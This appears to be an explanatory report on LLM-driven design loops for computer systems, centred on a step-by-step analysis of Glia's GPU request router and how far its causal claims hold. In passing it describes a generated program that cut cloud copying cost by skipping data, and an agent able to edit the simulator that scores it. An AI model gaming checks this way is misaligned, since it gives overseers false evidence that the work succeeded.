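# LLM agents that design computer systems by hypothesis and experiment, and how far their results can be trusted

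## The design task and the terms needed to follow it

Computer systems depend on small rules that decide which machine takes the next request, which data stay in fast memory and which job goes first. Engineers usually write these rules by hand, try them on recorded traffic and revise them, often for weeks. In the last few years, researchers have given part of this work to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which can also write code. The model proposes a rule as a short program, a test set-up runs it and measures its performance, and the model uses the result to write the next version. A repeated cycle like this is called a design loop.

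*Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design loop from MIT and includes a program that the loop's agent wrote to distribute chatbot requests among several GPUs, the processors that run language models. In a comment at the top of the code, the agent states that its rule cuts average response time by about 40 percent compared with the standard rule. The agent's explanation is that GPUs run short of memory partway through their work, and the new rule keeps a little memory free. Someone who operates such a cluster now has to decide whether to install the program.

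The measured gain applies only to the traffic on which the agent tested, but the reason for it, if true, also lets the operator predict where the gain will disappear. Hamadanian and colleagues note that the rule helps less when machines have plenty of memory and requests are short, as one would expect if a memory shortage was the problem. A wrong reason attached to a correct number can be worse than no reason, because the operator will rely on it in cases that nobody has measured.

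### The vocabulary

An LLM agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It issues a command, receives the output as text and chooses the next command. Glia's main agent, for instance, searches source code with Unix commands and writes its own scripts to analyse results. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can process at once. A Glia run ends when it fills this window, even if the design is unfinished.

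The evaluator is whatever runs a candidate design and returns measurements. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing a new CPU scheduler by building it into an operating system and recording response times for a mix of interactive and background programs. The evaluator is often a simulator, a program that predicts how a design would perform without running it on the real system. Glia's agent did most of its work in a simulator called Vidur, which simulated a cluster of four Nvidia A10 GPUs.

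A workload is the stream of requests or jobs used to measure a design. For Glia's main experiment, the team took message lengths from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and sent requests in bursts at an average of 7.5 per second. They also made 5 percent of the prompts and 5 percent of the answers ten times longer, to imitate models that write long chains of reasoning. They chose 7.5 per second because at lower rates all routing rules perform alike and at higher rates the cluster is saturated. That rate is sensible for comparing designs, but it means the headline gain applies to a fairly narrow range of loads.

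The baseline is the existing design that the new one is compared with. For Glia's agent, it was a rule that sends each request to the least busy GPU. Telemetry means detailed measurements from inside a run, as opposed to the single final score. In the Glia experiments, the simulator wrote a log line for every GPU at every routing decision, with the number of waiting requests, the number of running requests and the share of memory in use. An engineer can see from the final score that a design was slow, and may be able to use a log like this to find where the time went.

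### Serving a language model on several GPUs

The running example is the one Glia's agent worked on. A cluster holds several identical copies of a language model, each copy a replica. Requests arrive at a router, which picks a replica for each of them. (In Glia's prompts and code the router goes by the name "global scheduler", and each replica has a second scheduler of its own that decides what to process next.)

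Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a replica handles each request in two phases. In the prompt phase, or prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the user's text in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the output phase, or decode, it produces the rest one at a time, since each token depends on all those before it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the output phase takes up most of a request's time and leaves much of the GPU's computing power unused. Processing many requests together in a batch uses more of that power, but memory limits how many fit.

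What fills the memory is the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every one of its layers, and the system stores these so as not to compute them afresh each time. Kwon and colleagues work out the size for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters:

2 (key and value) × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB per token.

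A request of 2,048 tokens, the most that model can handle, therefore takes up to 1.6 GB. A GPU with 40 GB of memory has about 12 GB left for the cache after loading the model, enough for seven such requests. The model is old, but the same calculation applies to newer models with different values.

Earlier serving systems set aside enough memory for the longest possible answer as soon as a request started. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38 percent of the cache memory in those systems held actual token data. Their system, vLLM, which became widely used, divides the memory into blocks of fixed size and gives a request a new block only when its last one is full. According to *InferScale* (2026), modern engines still work this way, with blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. At that size, a prompt of 100 tokens takes seven blocks. If the answer runs to 1,000 tokens, the request holds 69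 blocks by the end.

The length of an answer is unknown until the model produces an end marker and stops. So a replica that had room for a request when it arrived may run out of memory many seconds later, because several answers have grown at once. When a running request needs a block of memory and none is free, vLLM evicts the newest request by taking back all of its blocks and returning it to the queue. The evicted request restarts when memory becomes free.

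Sources differ on how much work an evicted request loses. Hamadanian and colleagues write that it loses "all progress". Kwon and colleagues write that the tokens already generated survive as text, so the system can append them to the prompt and rebuild the whole cache in a single parallel pass, which can be much faster than the original generation. In the task description that the Glia team gave to competing methods, the finished part of the answer also counts as prompt when the request returns. A restart therefore requires a second prompt phase and another wait for memory, but the request keeps the text it has generated.

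vLLM's developers warn in their guide, *Optimization and Tuning*, that frequent evictions can still slow responses, and they provide a running count of evictions so that operators can watch for them. Recent versions can also copy displaced cache data to ordinary memory or disk and load it back, as Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM*. This feature serves later requests that reuse the same text, not requests evicted in mid-answer.

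Two summaries of response time, or latency, come up repeatedly. The mean is the ordinary average. The p95 latency is the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. Suppose 90 requests out of 100 take 10 seconds and the other ten take 100: the mean is 19 seconds and the p95 is 100. The two can move in opposite directions. A rule that lets short requests go first tends to pull the mean down, while the long ones wait longer and the p95 may rise. Glia's agent had instructions to lower the mean. (In a separate task, deciding how many GPUs to switch on, its instructions did include a p95 limit.)

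The baseline rule, least-loaded queue (LLQ), sends each new request to the replica with the fewest requests. Hamadanian and colleagues define this count once as the requests in the queue and once as all requests in flight, including running ones. The second definition is almost certainly the right one, because they compare LLQ with another rule that counts only the requests still waiting for memory, and the first definition would make the two rules hard to tell apart.

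LLQ is easy to build and works well when requests are similar, but it counts requests without considering how much memory each one uses. If one replica holds three requests near the end of 1,000-token answers, using about 207 blocks in all, and another holds four short requests using ten blocks each, LLQ sends the next request to the first replica, even though it has far less free memory.

A router could do much better if it had every answer's length in advance. In the simulator, each request includes its future output length as a data field, which the simulator uses to determine when to stop. The Glia team's instructions forbid the router from reading this field because no real router could. A program that read it might well get an excellent score but would be useless on a real cluster.

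### Why performance problems suit automation, and where they stop suiting it

Much of systems research is about designing faster systems. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper from the same Berkeley group, reports that over a third of the papers at five leading venues have a performance algorithm as their core contribution. It argues that such problems fit LLMs unusually well, but acknowledges exceptions.

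Language models suit this task partly because the candidates are short programs. The logic of a load balancer or a scheduler is a small part of the system around it, so a model can rewrite it in one go and a person can read the result. Across the ten tasks in one study, the programs from OpenEvolve, an open-source design loop, averaged 262 lines. This advantage disappears when an improvement needs matching changes in several places, such as the sender and receiver of a network protocol, and current loops handle such cases badly.

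Measurement is also cheap. Each of the ten tasks took between one and eight hours for 100 rounds and cost at most $30. Those figures depend on simulators and exclude the time researchers spent on the prompt and the evaluator, which Cheng and colleagues put at a few hours to a few days. If a single trial needs hours of GPU time or a large test cluster, searching hundreds of candidates becomes too slow or too expensive. It is also hard to build a cheap, accurate simulator for something as complicated as an operating system or a database. Cheap measurements can also be noisy. In one network task, the same program could score differently from run to run because the simulator varied the start times of data flows by a few milliseconds, and one of the loops then rejected about 90 percent or more of its proposals.

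A design must also be correct. For many performance problems, a basic check is easy, such as confirming that a load balancer scheduled every task or that a router forwarded every packet. Checking a program that rewrites database queries is much harder, because no general procedure can decide whether two queries always return the same answer. Even an easy check helps only if someone writes it. In a task about copying data between clouds at the lowest cost, the model produced a program that cut the cost by 90 percent by not sending some of the data, although complete delivery is simple to test.

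All of this concerns whether a design is fast and does its job. The operator in the opening example also wanted to know whether the agent understood why the design is fast, and measuring speed does not establish that, however easy and reliable the measurement is.

### From learned policies to Glia

The systems built from 2025 onwards reacted against earlier work. In the 2010s researchers trained decision rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earned a reward. Remy (2013) produced rules for network congestion this way, Pensieve (2017) chose the picture quality of streamed video, and Decima (2019) scheduled jobs on computing clusters. Many of these policies did well on benchmarks, but they were often neural networks, which an engineer could not read as a design, and they tended to fail outside the conditions of their training.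 Hamadanian and colleagues, whose senior members had helped to build all three systems, write that real deployments remain rare after hundreds of papers. In a 2025 post for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the Glia team call the earlier policies fragile and opaque. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024 with results in mathematics, searched for programs instead. An LLM wrote programs, an evaluator scored them, and the best ones went back into the prompt for the next round, so the result was at least code that a person could read.

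Google DeepMind extended the idea in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which has an open-source version called OpenEvolve. Both are score-driven loops, which choose the programs to keep and vary mainly by score. In October 2025 Cheng and colleagues applied OpenEvolve to a range of systems problems and reported a load-balancing algorithm five times faster than the best one known to them. They named the general approach AI-Driven Research for Systems, or ADRS. The first version of Glia appeared that month, and the published version in May 2026. Glia is a hypothesis-driven loop, in which the agent proposes a cause for the performance it observes, tests it by experiment and uses what it learns in its design. Its experiments used o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken, so its results show what models could do in 2025. Hamadanian and colleagues present the method as "avoiding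 the false paths of brute-force or code-mutation methods". A false path is a line of work that there was reason to abandon or never begin, given a correct reading of the evidence available at the time. The SIGOPS post uses the slightly more careful wording that Glia "aims to avoid" them.

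## How the two kinds of loop are built

In a score-driven loop, an ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model about once per round to write the next candidate. In Glia, the model runs the search itself, deciding which command to issue, what to measure and when to stop. Most other differences between the two kinds of loop follow from this one.

### The score-driven loop

Cheng and colleagues divide the work among five components. Storage holds the programs tried so far, with their scores. The solution selector picks some of them, the prompt generator builds a prompt around them, the solution generator sends that prompt to one or more LLMs, and the evaluator measures what comes back. A run goes as follows:

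1. A researcher supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator scores the starting program, and storage saves it.
2. The solution selector picks a parent, which is the program to improve, and a few other programs as examples.
3. The prompt generator combines the problem statement, background such as simulator code, and the chosen programs.
4. The solution generator sends the prompt to an LLM, which returns either an edit to the parent or a complete new program.
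5. The evaluator runs the new program on a fixed set of workloads and returns a score, sometimes with error messages or comments.
6. Storage saves the program, its score and the feedback.
7. The loop goes back to step 2 until a design is good enough, the budget runs out or the researcher stops it.

The choice of parent in step 2 matters because a selector that always took the best program would keep refining one idea, and some good ideas look bad at first. In one of the Berkeley tasks, the program had to spread the parts of a large model evenly over GPUs. The winning design assigned them in a zigzag, so that with four GPUs the eight busiest parts went to GPUs 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. When this pattern first appeared, it sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only later, when a program used it at several stages of the calculation. A selector that considered only the current best program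 could easily have discarded the pattern before then.

OpenEvolve protects such ideas with an archive and islands. The archive uses MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into cells by features such as their length and how much their text differs from other programs, and keeps the best program in each cell. A long program therefore cannot displace a short one just by scoring higher. Islands are populations that develop separately and occasionally exchange some programs, which is called migration.

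Habibi, Fang and Nawab (2026) give a full set of OpenEvolve settings in *HakiCC*, which presents a system that designs database protocols. They ran OpenEvolve for 1,000 rounds with three islands of 100 cells each. Every 50 generations, each island shared 15 percent of its programs with its neighbours. The selector chose the parent at random from the island 30 percent of the time and from the archive's best programs the other 70 percent. The model then saw the parent, two other programs from the same island and the island's three highest scorers.

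Hamadanian and colleagues used quite different values when they ran OpenEvolve for comparison with Glia, setting six islands and 60 percent exploration. With a limit of 100 simulations, each island gets about 17 programs, which is not many for an evolutionary search.

The Berkeley group compared OpenEvolve with two other open-source loops, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. All three use islands, but they differ in most other respects:

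| | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of parent | Random program from an island, or one from the archive | Any program that no other program beats across the test cases | Weighted draw from the archive, favouring novel programs and those with few descendants |
| What the model sees | Parent, three top programs, two diverse ones | Parent, with execution traces and metrics from a small batch of tests | Parent, six archive programs, recommendations based on summaries of earlier ones |
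| Check on a new program | Full evaluation, no separate test of correctness | Must improve on the small batch before full evaluation | Only correct programs can become parents |
| Cost per round | One LLM call | About one LLM call and 6 to 11 evaluations | One LLM call and one text-similarity call, plus 12 LLM calls every ten rounds |

Suppose GEPA is choosing parents from three programs. Program A scores 9 on one workload and 3 on another, B scores 5 on both, and C scores 4 on both. A and B can both become parents, because each beats the other on one workload. C cannot, because B beats it on both. This method keeps specialized programs that selection by average score might eliminate.

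Every ten rounds, ShinkaEvolve makes extra calls to a model, which summarises recent programs and recommends what to try next. In a task about placing models on GPUs, the model identified that greedy and local search had stalled, and its advice led later rounds to a binary search, which worked better. In the task of copying data between clouds, it advised reusing network links to save money but overlooked the congestion on shared links, which slows transfers, and scores fell. The advice was a causal claim about the system, and the loop had no separate step for testing it before adding it to the prompts.

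The amount of detail the evaluator returns also affects the search. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a task where a program must finish jobs before a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. The search cut costs by 7.7 percent when the evaluator returned only the average cost, by 13.0 percent when it added the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2 percent when it returned a full breakdown of every scenario. They conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting, meaning designs that fit the test cases too closely. They tested only one task, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. In all three versions, a person decided before the search began what the model could learn from a run.

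### The hypothesis-driven loop

Glia is modelled on a PhD student and an advisor. The Researcher does the technical work, with access to a command line and its own copy of the simulator's code. The Supervisor answers the Researcher's messages so that a human user doesn't have to. The Supervisor has no access to the code and works only from the task description and what the Researcher writes.

1. The user describes the system, the metric, the constraints and the baseline's result, and gives the command that runs the benchmark.
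2. The Researcher searches the simulator's code, runs the baseline and tries a few simple alternatives.
3. It analyses the logs. If they lack a quantity it needs, it adds code to the simulator to record that quantity and runs the benchmark again.
4. It states a hypothesis about what limits performance.
5. It writes a design or an experiment based on the hypothesis, runs it and examines both the score and the telemetry.
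6. It revises the hypothesis or the design and goes back to step 3.
7. Whenever the Researcher pauses to report, the Supervisor replies, usually with "continue" and occasionally with a question or a reminder.
8. The run ends when the Researcher considers the work finished or its context window is full.

In the score-driven loop, software carries out each step in order. Here, by contrast, the Researcher is instructed to carry out steps 2 to 6. Hamadanian and colleagues describe nothing in the software that would stop it from skipping one, for example by building a design on a hypothesis it never tested.

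In Glia's prompt for the routing task, the user also sets a target. The user gives the response time of the baseline, LLQ, asks the agent not to come back until it has beaten that time, and adds that a much larger improvement should be possible. The prompt for the competing methods has no target, but it explains how a GPU evicts newer requests when its memory runs out, which Glia's prompt leaves out. It is hard to say which side had the better start, because the competing methods were told the key mechanism but could not check how often it occurred, while Glia's Researcher had to find the mechanism but could then count the cases.

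### What the two system prompts require

A system prompt is the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task. The Researcher's system prompt instructs it to understand the system before changing it, run controlled experiments, compare each idea with the baseline and with its own earlier designs, and investigate results that conflict with its expectations. It should also "measure one level deeper", because totals and averages can hide the behaviour that matters.

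Another instruction is to prefer the simpler of two designs that perform about equally well. The prompt for the competing methods has no such instruction. Hamadanian and colleagues attribute the readability of Glia's programs to reasoning about ideas instead of code, but some of it may come from this instruction.

The prompt's section on integrity requires the Researcher to be truthful about its state, actions and results. It must not claim to have run an experiment, written code or read a file unless it has done so, and it must not bluff "to save face". It must also say when it is waiting for a result or when something is unclear. The instruction is sensible, but the Supervisor cannot open the result files, so it has no independent way to check a report. The section also deals mainly with what the Researcher did, so an agent that ran every experiment it reported but drew the wrong conclusion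 would not have broken the rule.

The prompt also encourages the Researcher to modify the simulator to add measurements, change experimental conditions or make simulations run faster. Glia needs the added measurements to investigate causes. The other two kinds of change are riskier because they can also alter the score. In the routing task, the Researcher may change only the router and must leave the behaviour of each GPU's own scheduler alone, but the same agent that writes the design can edit the simulator that scores it. The prompt also tells the Researcher that the simulator "accurately models the system's behavior", which gives it little reason to look for errors there. Hamadanian and colleagues do not mention scoring the final programs in an untouched copy of the simulator. They did rebuild the routing rule on real GPUs, where it still beat the baseline, so an altered simulator cannot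 account for the whole gain.

Most of the Supervisor's prompt limits how far it can intervene. It should let the Researcher continue with whatever it is exploring, keep its replies short, and use only what the Researcher has already tried or found, never introducing an idea of its own. In one run, the Researcher had cut the mean response time from 55 to 28 seconds against a target of 22 and was about to stop. The Supervisor pointed out that the Researcher had tested two of its ideas separately and asked whether it had measured them together. It also suggested limiting how far the router could reorder the queue, an idea from early in the run that the Researcher had never pursued. The Researcher went back to both and got past the point where it had been stuck. Under the prompt's wording these were reminders, but choosing which old idea to bring up, and when, is a fair part of an advisor's job.

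This prompt does not instruct the Supervisor to halt progress along clearly unproductive paths. Hamadanian and colleagues write in the paper that the Supervisor does this, and *Teach AI to Design Computer Systems Like a Researcher*, a post from the Glia team, makes the same claim. Its actual instructions are to leave an active line of work uninterrupted and to step in when the Researcher is stuck or gives up. An agent following those rules would be good at preventing an early exit but much less likely to stop a Researcher that is actively pursuing a mistake.

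### The context limit and repeated runs

Everything in a Glia run goes into one context window, including the code the Researcher reads, the output of its commands and its own reasoning. This gives the Researcher a continuous record of what it did and why. As the record grows, the model attends less evenly to the earlier parts, and once the window is full, a larger simulation budget cannot extend the run. The team found that a single run did about as well with a budget of 15 simulations as with 100, because it usually finished or filled the window before it could use the extra simulations.

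Their remedy is best-of-N, in which several independent runs start from the same task and the highest-scoring design is kept. In the parallel version, four runs go at the same time. In the sequential version, they go one after another, and the user can stop as soon as a result is good enough. About half of single runs matched a human expert's design, so if runs are independent, the chance that all four fall short is about one in 16. Four runs gave most of the benefit, and increasing the number to six added little.

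A single run costs about $4.95 in model fees and takes one to two hours. Four parallel runs cost about $20 and take roughly two hours, while three or four sequential runs cost $20 to $30 and take about six hours. The score-driven competitors each cost less than $10 and took one to two hours. Hamadanian and colleagues argue against economising on model fees because experiments on a real GPU cluster would cost far more. That is plausible, but they did not test it, since their searches ran in a simulator, where experiments are cheap.

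Best-of-N also brings back some of the problems Glia was designed to avoid. The runs share nothing, so if one finds the cause of a slowdown, the next has to find it again. The final choice among them depends only on the benchmark score, not on the reasoning behind each design. The team's later system, Engram, lets progress carry over from one agent to the next.

### What each loop can learn from a run

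The evaluator in a score-driven loop returns only what its author chose to report. If the score falls and the report does not include evictions, the model can only guess at them. Glia's Researcher can add the missing column to the log and run the program again. It can also run a simulation just to answer a question, such as where the baseline loses time, whereas a score-driven loop uses every simulation to test a candidate design.

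This also changes what the search varies. OpenEvolve varies programs and keeps an idea only as long as some program containing it scores well, so a good idea can be lost because of a bug. The Researcher can see from the telemetry that a design fixed the problem it was meant to fix, even though the score got worse, and keep the idea while it looks for the bug.

Score-driven loops have better long-term memory in one sense, because they can store hundreds of programs for as long as the search lasts. But the model is given only a handful at a time, and the reasoning behind them is lost unless it is recorded in a code comment or a summary. Cheng and colleagues report that searches often return to heuristics that have already failed. Glia's context window also holds the reasoning behind its designs, but only until the window is full.

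A score-driven search generally stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not further improvement is possible. Glia's Researcher can stop because the evidence suggests that little improvement remains. It can also stop because it has wrongly convinced itself of this, and much of the Supervisor's prompt is meant to prevent that mistake.

### Systems in between

The post from the Glia team compares code mutation to fixing a car by swapping parts at random without opening the hood. The comparison suits a loop that returns a single number, but it is unfair to GEPA, which shows the model execution traces and prompts it to reflect on them in words before it writes the next version. Still, GEPA's model sees only what the evaluator's author exposed, and it cannot request a new experiment to test its diagnosis.

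Evolution of Heuristics, a 2024 system that was another of Glia's competitors, adds a "thought" step in which the model describes its idea in words as well as writing it in code. The system then evolves the thoughts and code together using five standard prompts. Two ask the model for new heuristics that combine or depart from existing ones, and the other three ask it to modify a heuristic, adjust its parameters or remove redundant parts. In the thought, the model describes how its design works, but it need not explain why the current system is slow. The only test of the thought is the score of the program that goes with it.

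Even in a plain score-driven loop, the models do some reasoning within each call. FunSearch's program for the routing task, which its header describes as "eviction-aware", forecasts the length of each answer and holds a request back when the forecast memory use of its GPU is too high. These features rest on causal ideas about the system, but the search does not show which of those ideas the measurements support.

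General coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can run either loop, since a user could ask one to produce 100 variants and keep the fastest, or to find the bottleneck first. Cheng and colleagues count these agents as examples of ADRS because they write code, test it and revise it. In one comparison, the Glia team gave OpenAI's Codex the same task and full access to the simulator, leaving out only the Researcher's instructions and the Supervisor. Glia is, in effect, a coding agent with a research method in its prompt and a second agent to keep it going.

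### Databases and analog circuits

The same methods are starting to appear in other kinds of engineering, usually in mixed forms. HakiCC designs concurrency control protocols, the rules a database follows when many transactions use the same data at once. The result must be the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order. If transaction 1 came before transaction 2 on one record and after it on another, no such order exists. HakiCC's checker records a test run, draws an arrow from the earlier transaction to the later one wherever two conflict on a record, and rejects the protocol if the arrows form a circle.

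In the first of its two stages, one agent proposes a protocol for a particular application, explains why it should be fast, and argues that it is correct. A second agent turns the proposal into code, and the checker returns a trace of any failure for repair, up to 50 times. Another model scores the design for novelty and can force a fresh start. The second stage passes the working protocol to OpenEvolve, with a score that weights correctness and speed equally. At the end, only programs that pass every correctness test can be selected.

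Habibi and colleagues report ten protocols, all of which passed the checker, and say that the second stage made nine of them faster. One of them, SADL, shows that flawed code can pass the checker. Its correctness argument relies on giving each transaction a sequence number that fixes its place in the order. The first-stage code could assign the same number twice, but it passed because the checker can detect errors only in the runs it observes. OpenEvolve removed this flaw and two others, and throughput rose by between 52 and 406 percent depending on the load. Those gains came from making the code match the design. HakiCC never tests the first agent's explanation of why a protocol should be fast.

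*AnaFlow* (Ahmadzadeh, Chen and Gielen, 2025) applies the pattern to analog circuits, where the task is to choose component sizes so that a given circuit meets targets for properties such as gain and power use. Four agents first study the circuit and propose starting values. A reviewer and a sizer then take turns. The reviewer runs a simulation and explains which targets the circuit misses and why, and the sizer changes the values in response. They begin with five to ten rounds of quick checks on the circuit's steady state, then run at most 20 full simulations.

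If that is not enough, the reviewer watches for stalled progress and can recommend a conventional numerical optimiser. The sizer decides whether to use it and how many simulations to allow. AnaFlow uses score-driven search as a tool inside a reasoning-based loop, whereas HakiCC runs it as a separate stage after the design is complete. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AnaFlow met the requirements for a simple amplifier within ten full simulations. A harder one took fewer than 100 full simulations and one call to the optimiser. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues tested only these two circuits, both in simulation.

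AnaFlow's reviewer can choose between a quick simulation and a full one, and HakiCC's agents receive whatever the checker reports. Unlike Glia's Researcher, the agents in these two systems cannot add a new measurement to the simulator when the existing ones fail to explain a result.

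## One run followed step by step: Glia's request router

Hamadanian and colleagues describe one Glia run in detail. Glia cut the simulated cluster's mean response time from about 40 seconds to under 23, in 20 simulations and less than two hours. A researcher with more than 20 years of experience needed over two weeks and more than 100 simulations to reach similar insights. The run was one of Glia's better ones, since single runs averaged 35.6 seconds.

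### Ten attempts and a measurement

The Researcher first ran the baseline, least-loaded queue (LLQ), and then tried simple alternatives. One counted only the requests still waiting for memory, and others were versions of LLQ that also factored in how full each replica's memory was. After about ten experiments, none had improved much on LLQ.

The Researcher then changed its approach. It wrote that it would stop iterating "blindly" and measure where the time went, and it listed queueing, execution, evictions and memory pressure as places to look. It added measurements to the simulator and compared the requests that a GPU had evicted and restarted with all the others:

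| | Share of requests | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Not restarted | 74% | 37.40 s |
| Restarted | 26% | 48.12 s |

These figures agree with the baseline's score, since 0.74 × 37.40 + 0.26 × 48.12 is about 40.2 seconds. According to *Teach AI to Design Computer Systems Like a Researcher*, Glia found the memory problem in about an hour, while the human expert needed several days.

The Researcher hypothesized that uneven memory use across the replicas caused restarts, and that restarts wasted execution time. The measurements showed that restarts were common and that restarted requests took about 10.7 seconds longer, but memory use was not compared between replicas, so the imbalance was still a guess.

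It is also uncertain how much of the 10.7 seconds the restarts caused. A request with a long answer takes longer anyway, and it is more likely to lose its memory and be restarted because it spends more time on the GPU. So some of the restarted requests would probably have been slow even without a restart.

### From balancing memory to holding requests back

If imbalance was the cause, spreading memory use more evenly should have helped. The Researcher wrote several routers to do this. Judging by their names, one balanced free memory, another balanced prompt tokens, and two others treated requests differently by size. The best router at this stage, "least outstanding blocks", improved on LLQ by only 3 percent, or a little over one second. The Researcher reported this and said it would continue.

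The Supervisor then asked why the number of restarts had not fallen and whether something was "structurally wrong" with the approach. The question contained no new idea, but it made the Researcher explain its failures before writing another router. The Researcher gave three reasons:

1. Because answers grow after a request starts, a replica can run out of memory even if the router balanced the load perfectly when the request arrived.
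2. The router cannot foresee that growth. A prompt of 50 tokens with an answer of 1,500 will eventually need about 94 more blocks.
3. Average memory use had stayed above 90 percent with every router tried. Moving requests between replicas left too little free memory overall, so one request that needed another block could set off a string of evictions.

This explanation replaces the first hypothesis, because imbalance cannot be the main problem if perfectly balanced replicas still evict requests. The new diagnosis was that the cluster as a whole accepted too much work at once, which also explained why balancing had gained so little. The Researcher made good use of a negative result. *Teach AI to Design Computer Systems Like a Researcher* leaves this correction out and describes uneven load as what "everyone assumed", although the Researcher's own first hypothesis was a version of that assumption.

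The Researcher's next design held requests back at the router. It estimated how much memory each request would eventually need and sent it to the chosen replica only if that replica would still have some memory free. Hamadanian and colleagues call this design the Head-Room Allocator (HRA). It has two adjustable values, the expected ratio of answer length to prompt length and the share of memory to keep free.

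The first version almost eliminated restarts, but the mean response time rose to more than 50 seconds. The reported restart rate was under 0.001 percent. At 7.5 requests per second, a 1,000-second simulation contains about 7,500 requests, so even one restart would give a rate of about 0.013 percent. Either there were no restarts, or the figure was a fraction rather than a percentage, like the 0.26 that the Researcher had printed earlier, in which case about seven requests restarted.

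The SIGOPS post attributes the slowdown to the delay in admitting requests, which waited at the router while memory they could have used was free. Smaller batches also leave more of a GPU's computing power idle, so the cluster probably finished less work per second.

This version scored badly, but the Researcher kept the idea because it had eliminated the restarts, and treated the slowdown as a tuning problem. A quick search over the two values brought the mean below 40 seconds. Two further experiments, which Hamadanian and colleagues do not describe, brought it to just above 30 seconds. About 20 percent of requests now restarted, mostly early in processing, when they had little progress to lose.

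The Supervisor then reminded the Researcher of a rule it had tested earlier, shortest-prompt-first. The idea comes from a classic result about queues. Suppose three jobs that need 10, 2 and 1 seconds arrive together at a machine that handles one at a time. In that order they finish after 10, 12 and 13 seconds, an average of 11.7. With the shortest job first, they finish after 1, 3 and 13 seconds, an average of 5.7, although the machine does the same work. How long a request will take isn't known in advance, so the router uses prompt length as a rough substitute.

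Combining the two rules gave the final result:

| Router | Restarts | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| LLQ | 26% of requests | 40 s |
| First head-room version | Almost none | Over 50 s |
| Tuned head-room version | About 20% of requests | Just above 30 s |
| Head-room with shortest-prompt-first | 44% fewer than LLQ | Under 23 s |

### The head-room rule in code

The published program has about 50 lines of logic. The simulator calls it whenever a request arrives or finishes, and each time it does the following:

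1. It sorts the requests waiting at the router by prompt length, with the shortest first. If two prompts have the same length, the earlier arrival goes first.
2. For each replica, it adds the blocks now in use to the blocks that the requests in that replica's own queue will need.
3. It takes the first request at the router and estimates the memory that it will need.
4. It rules out every replica that would have less than 3 percent of its blocks free after accepting the request.
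5. Among the remaining replicas, it chooses the one with the lowest projected memory use, and it breaks ties by the number of requests. It then updates its estimate for that replica and goes on to the next request.
6. If no replica has room, it stops until the next call.

The estimate in step 3 uses a ratio of 0.6, which means that the program expects 60 answer tokens for every 100 prompt tokens. With blocks of 16 tokens, the formula is:

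blocks needed = prompt tokens × (1 + 0.6) ÷ 16, rounded up.

A 400-token prompt therefore needs 400 × 1.6 ÷ 16 = 40 blocks, 25 for the prompt and 15 for the expected answer.

Suppose each replica has 1,000 blocks, a round number chosen for the example. The 3 percent reserve is then 30 blocks. The request with the 400-token prompt is first in the router's queue, and the four replicas are in this state:

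| Replica | Blocks in use | Blocks for its own queue | Total with the new request | Left free | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 910 | 30 | 980 | 20 | No room |
| B | 890 | 45 | 975 | 25 | No room |
| C | 870 | 50 | 960 | 40 | Possible |
| D | 840 | 70 | 950 | 50 | Chosen |

A and B have enough memory for the request, but accepting it would use part of the reserve. C and D both qualify, and D has the lower total.

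If the next prompt has 420 tokens, it needs 42 blocks. D now has a projected total of 950 blocks, so adding the request would leave only 8 free. Adding it to C would leave 38 free, so the router sends it there. A third prompt of 450 tokens needs 45 blocks and fits nowhere, so it waits at the router. LLQ would have sent on all three requests immediately.

The program protects less memory than its name suggests. It allows for the growth of an answer only while the request is waiting in a replica's queue. Once the request starts, the program counts only the blocks the request holds at that moment. The 400-token request counts as 40 blocks while it waits and as 25 when it begins to run. The router then treats the 15 blocks for its answer as free and can assign them to another request before the answer has grown into them. Only the 3 percent reserve protects the growth of running requests. FunSearch's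 program for the same task is harder to read, but it counts the expected growth of running requests.

The estimate also fails on the Researcher's own example. For a prompt of 50 tokens, the program sets aside 50 × 1.6 ÷ 16 = 5 blocks, but with an answer of 1,500 tokens, the request uses 97. The workload contains many such requests. The program can't predict very long answers from short prompts, because the team chose which answers to lengthen without regard to their prompts.

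One comment in the code describes the 0.6 as the average ratio of answer tokens to prompt tokens, and another describes it as "pessimistic". It cannot easily be both, because an average leaves no margin for answers that are longer than usual.

### How much of the gain restarts can explain

Hamadanian and colleagues attribute the improvement to a 44 percent drop in the number of restarts. The calculations below use their published figures, but the calculations and conclusions are this report's own.

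Restarted requests made up 26 percent of the total and took 10.7 seconds longer than the others. Removing that extra delay would lower the mean by 0.26 × 10.7, or about 2.8 seconds. The final router removed only 44 percent of the restarts, which would account for about 1.2 seconds of the total 17-second gain.

The response times of requests that never restarted support the same conclusion. They averaged 37.4 seconds under LLQ, so the mean could fall below 23 seconds only if the new router made these requests much faster too. The Researcher had the figures for this calculation before it wrote its first memory-balancing router. The user had asked for an improvement of about 30 percent, or 12 seconds, and removing the extra delay of restarted requests would have achieved less than a quarter of that.

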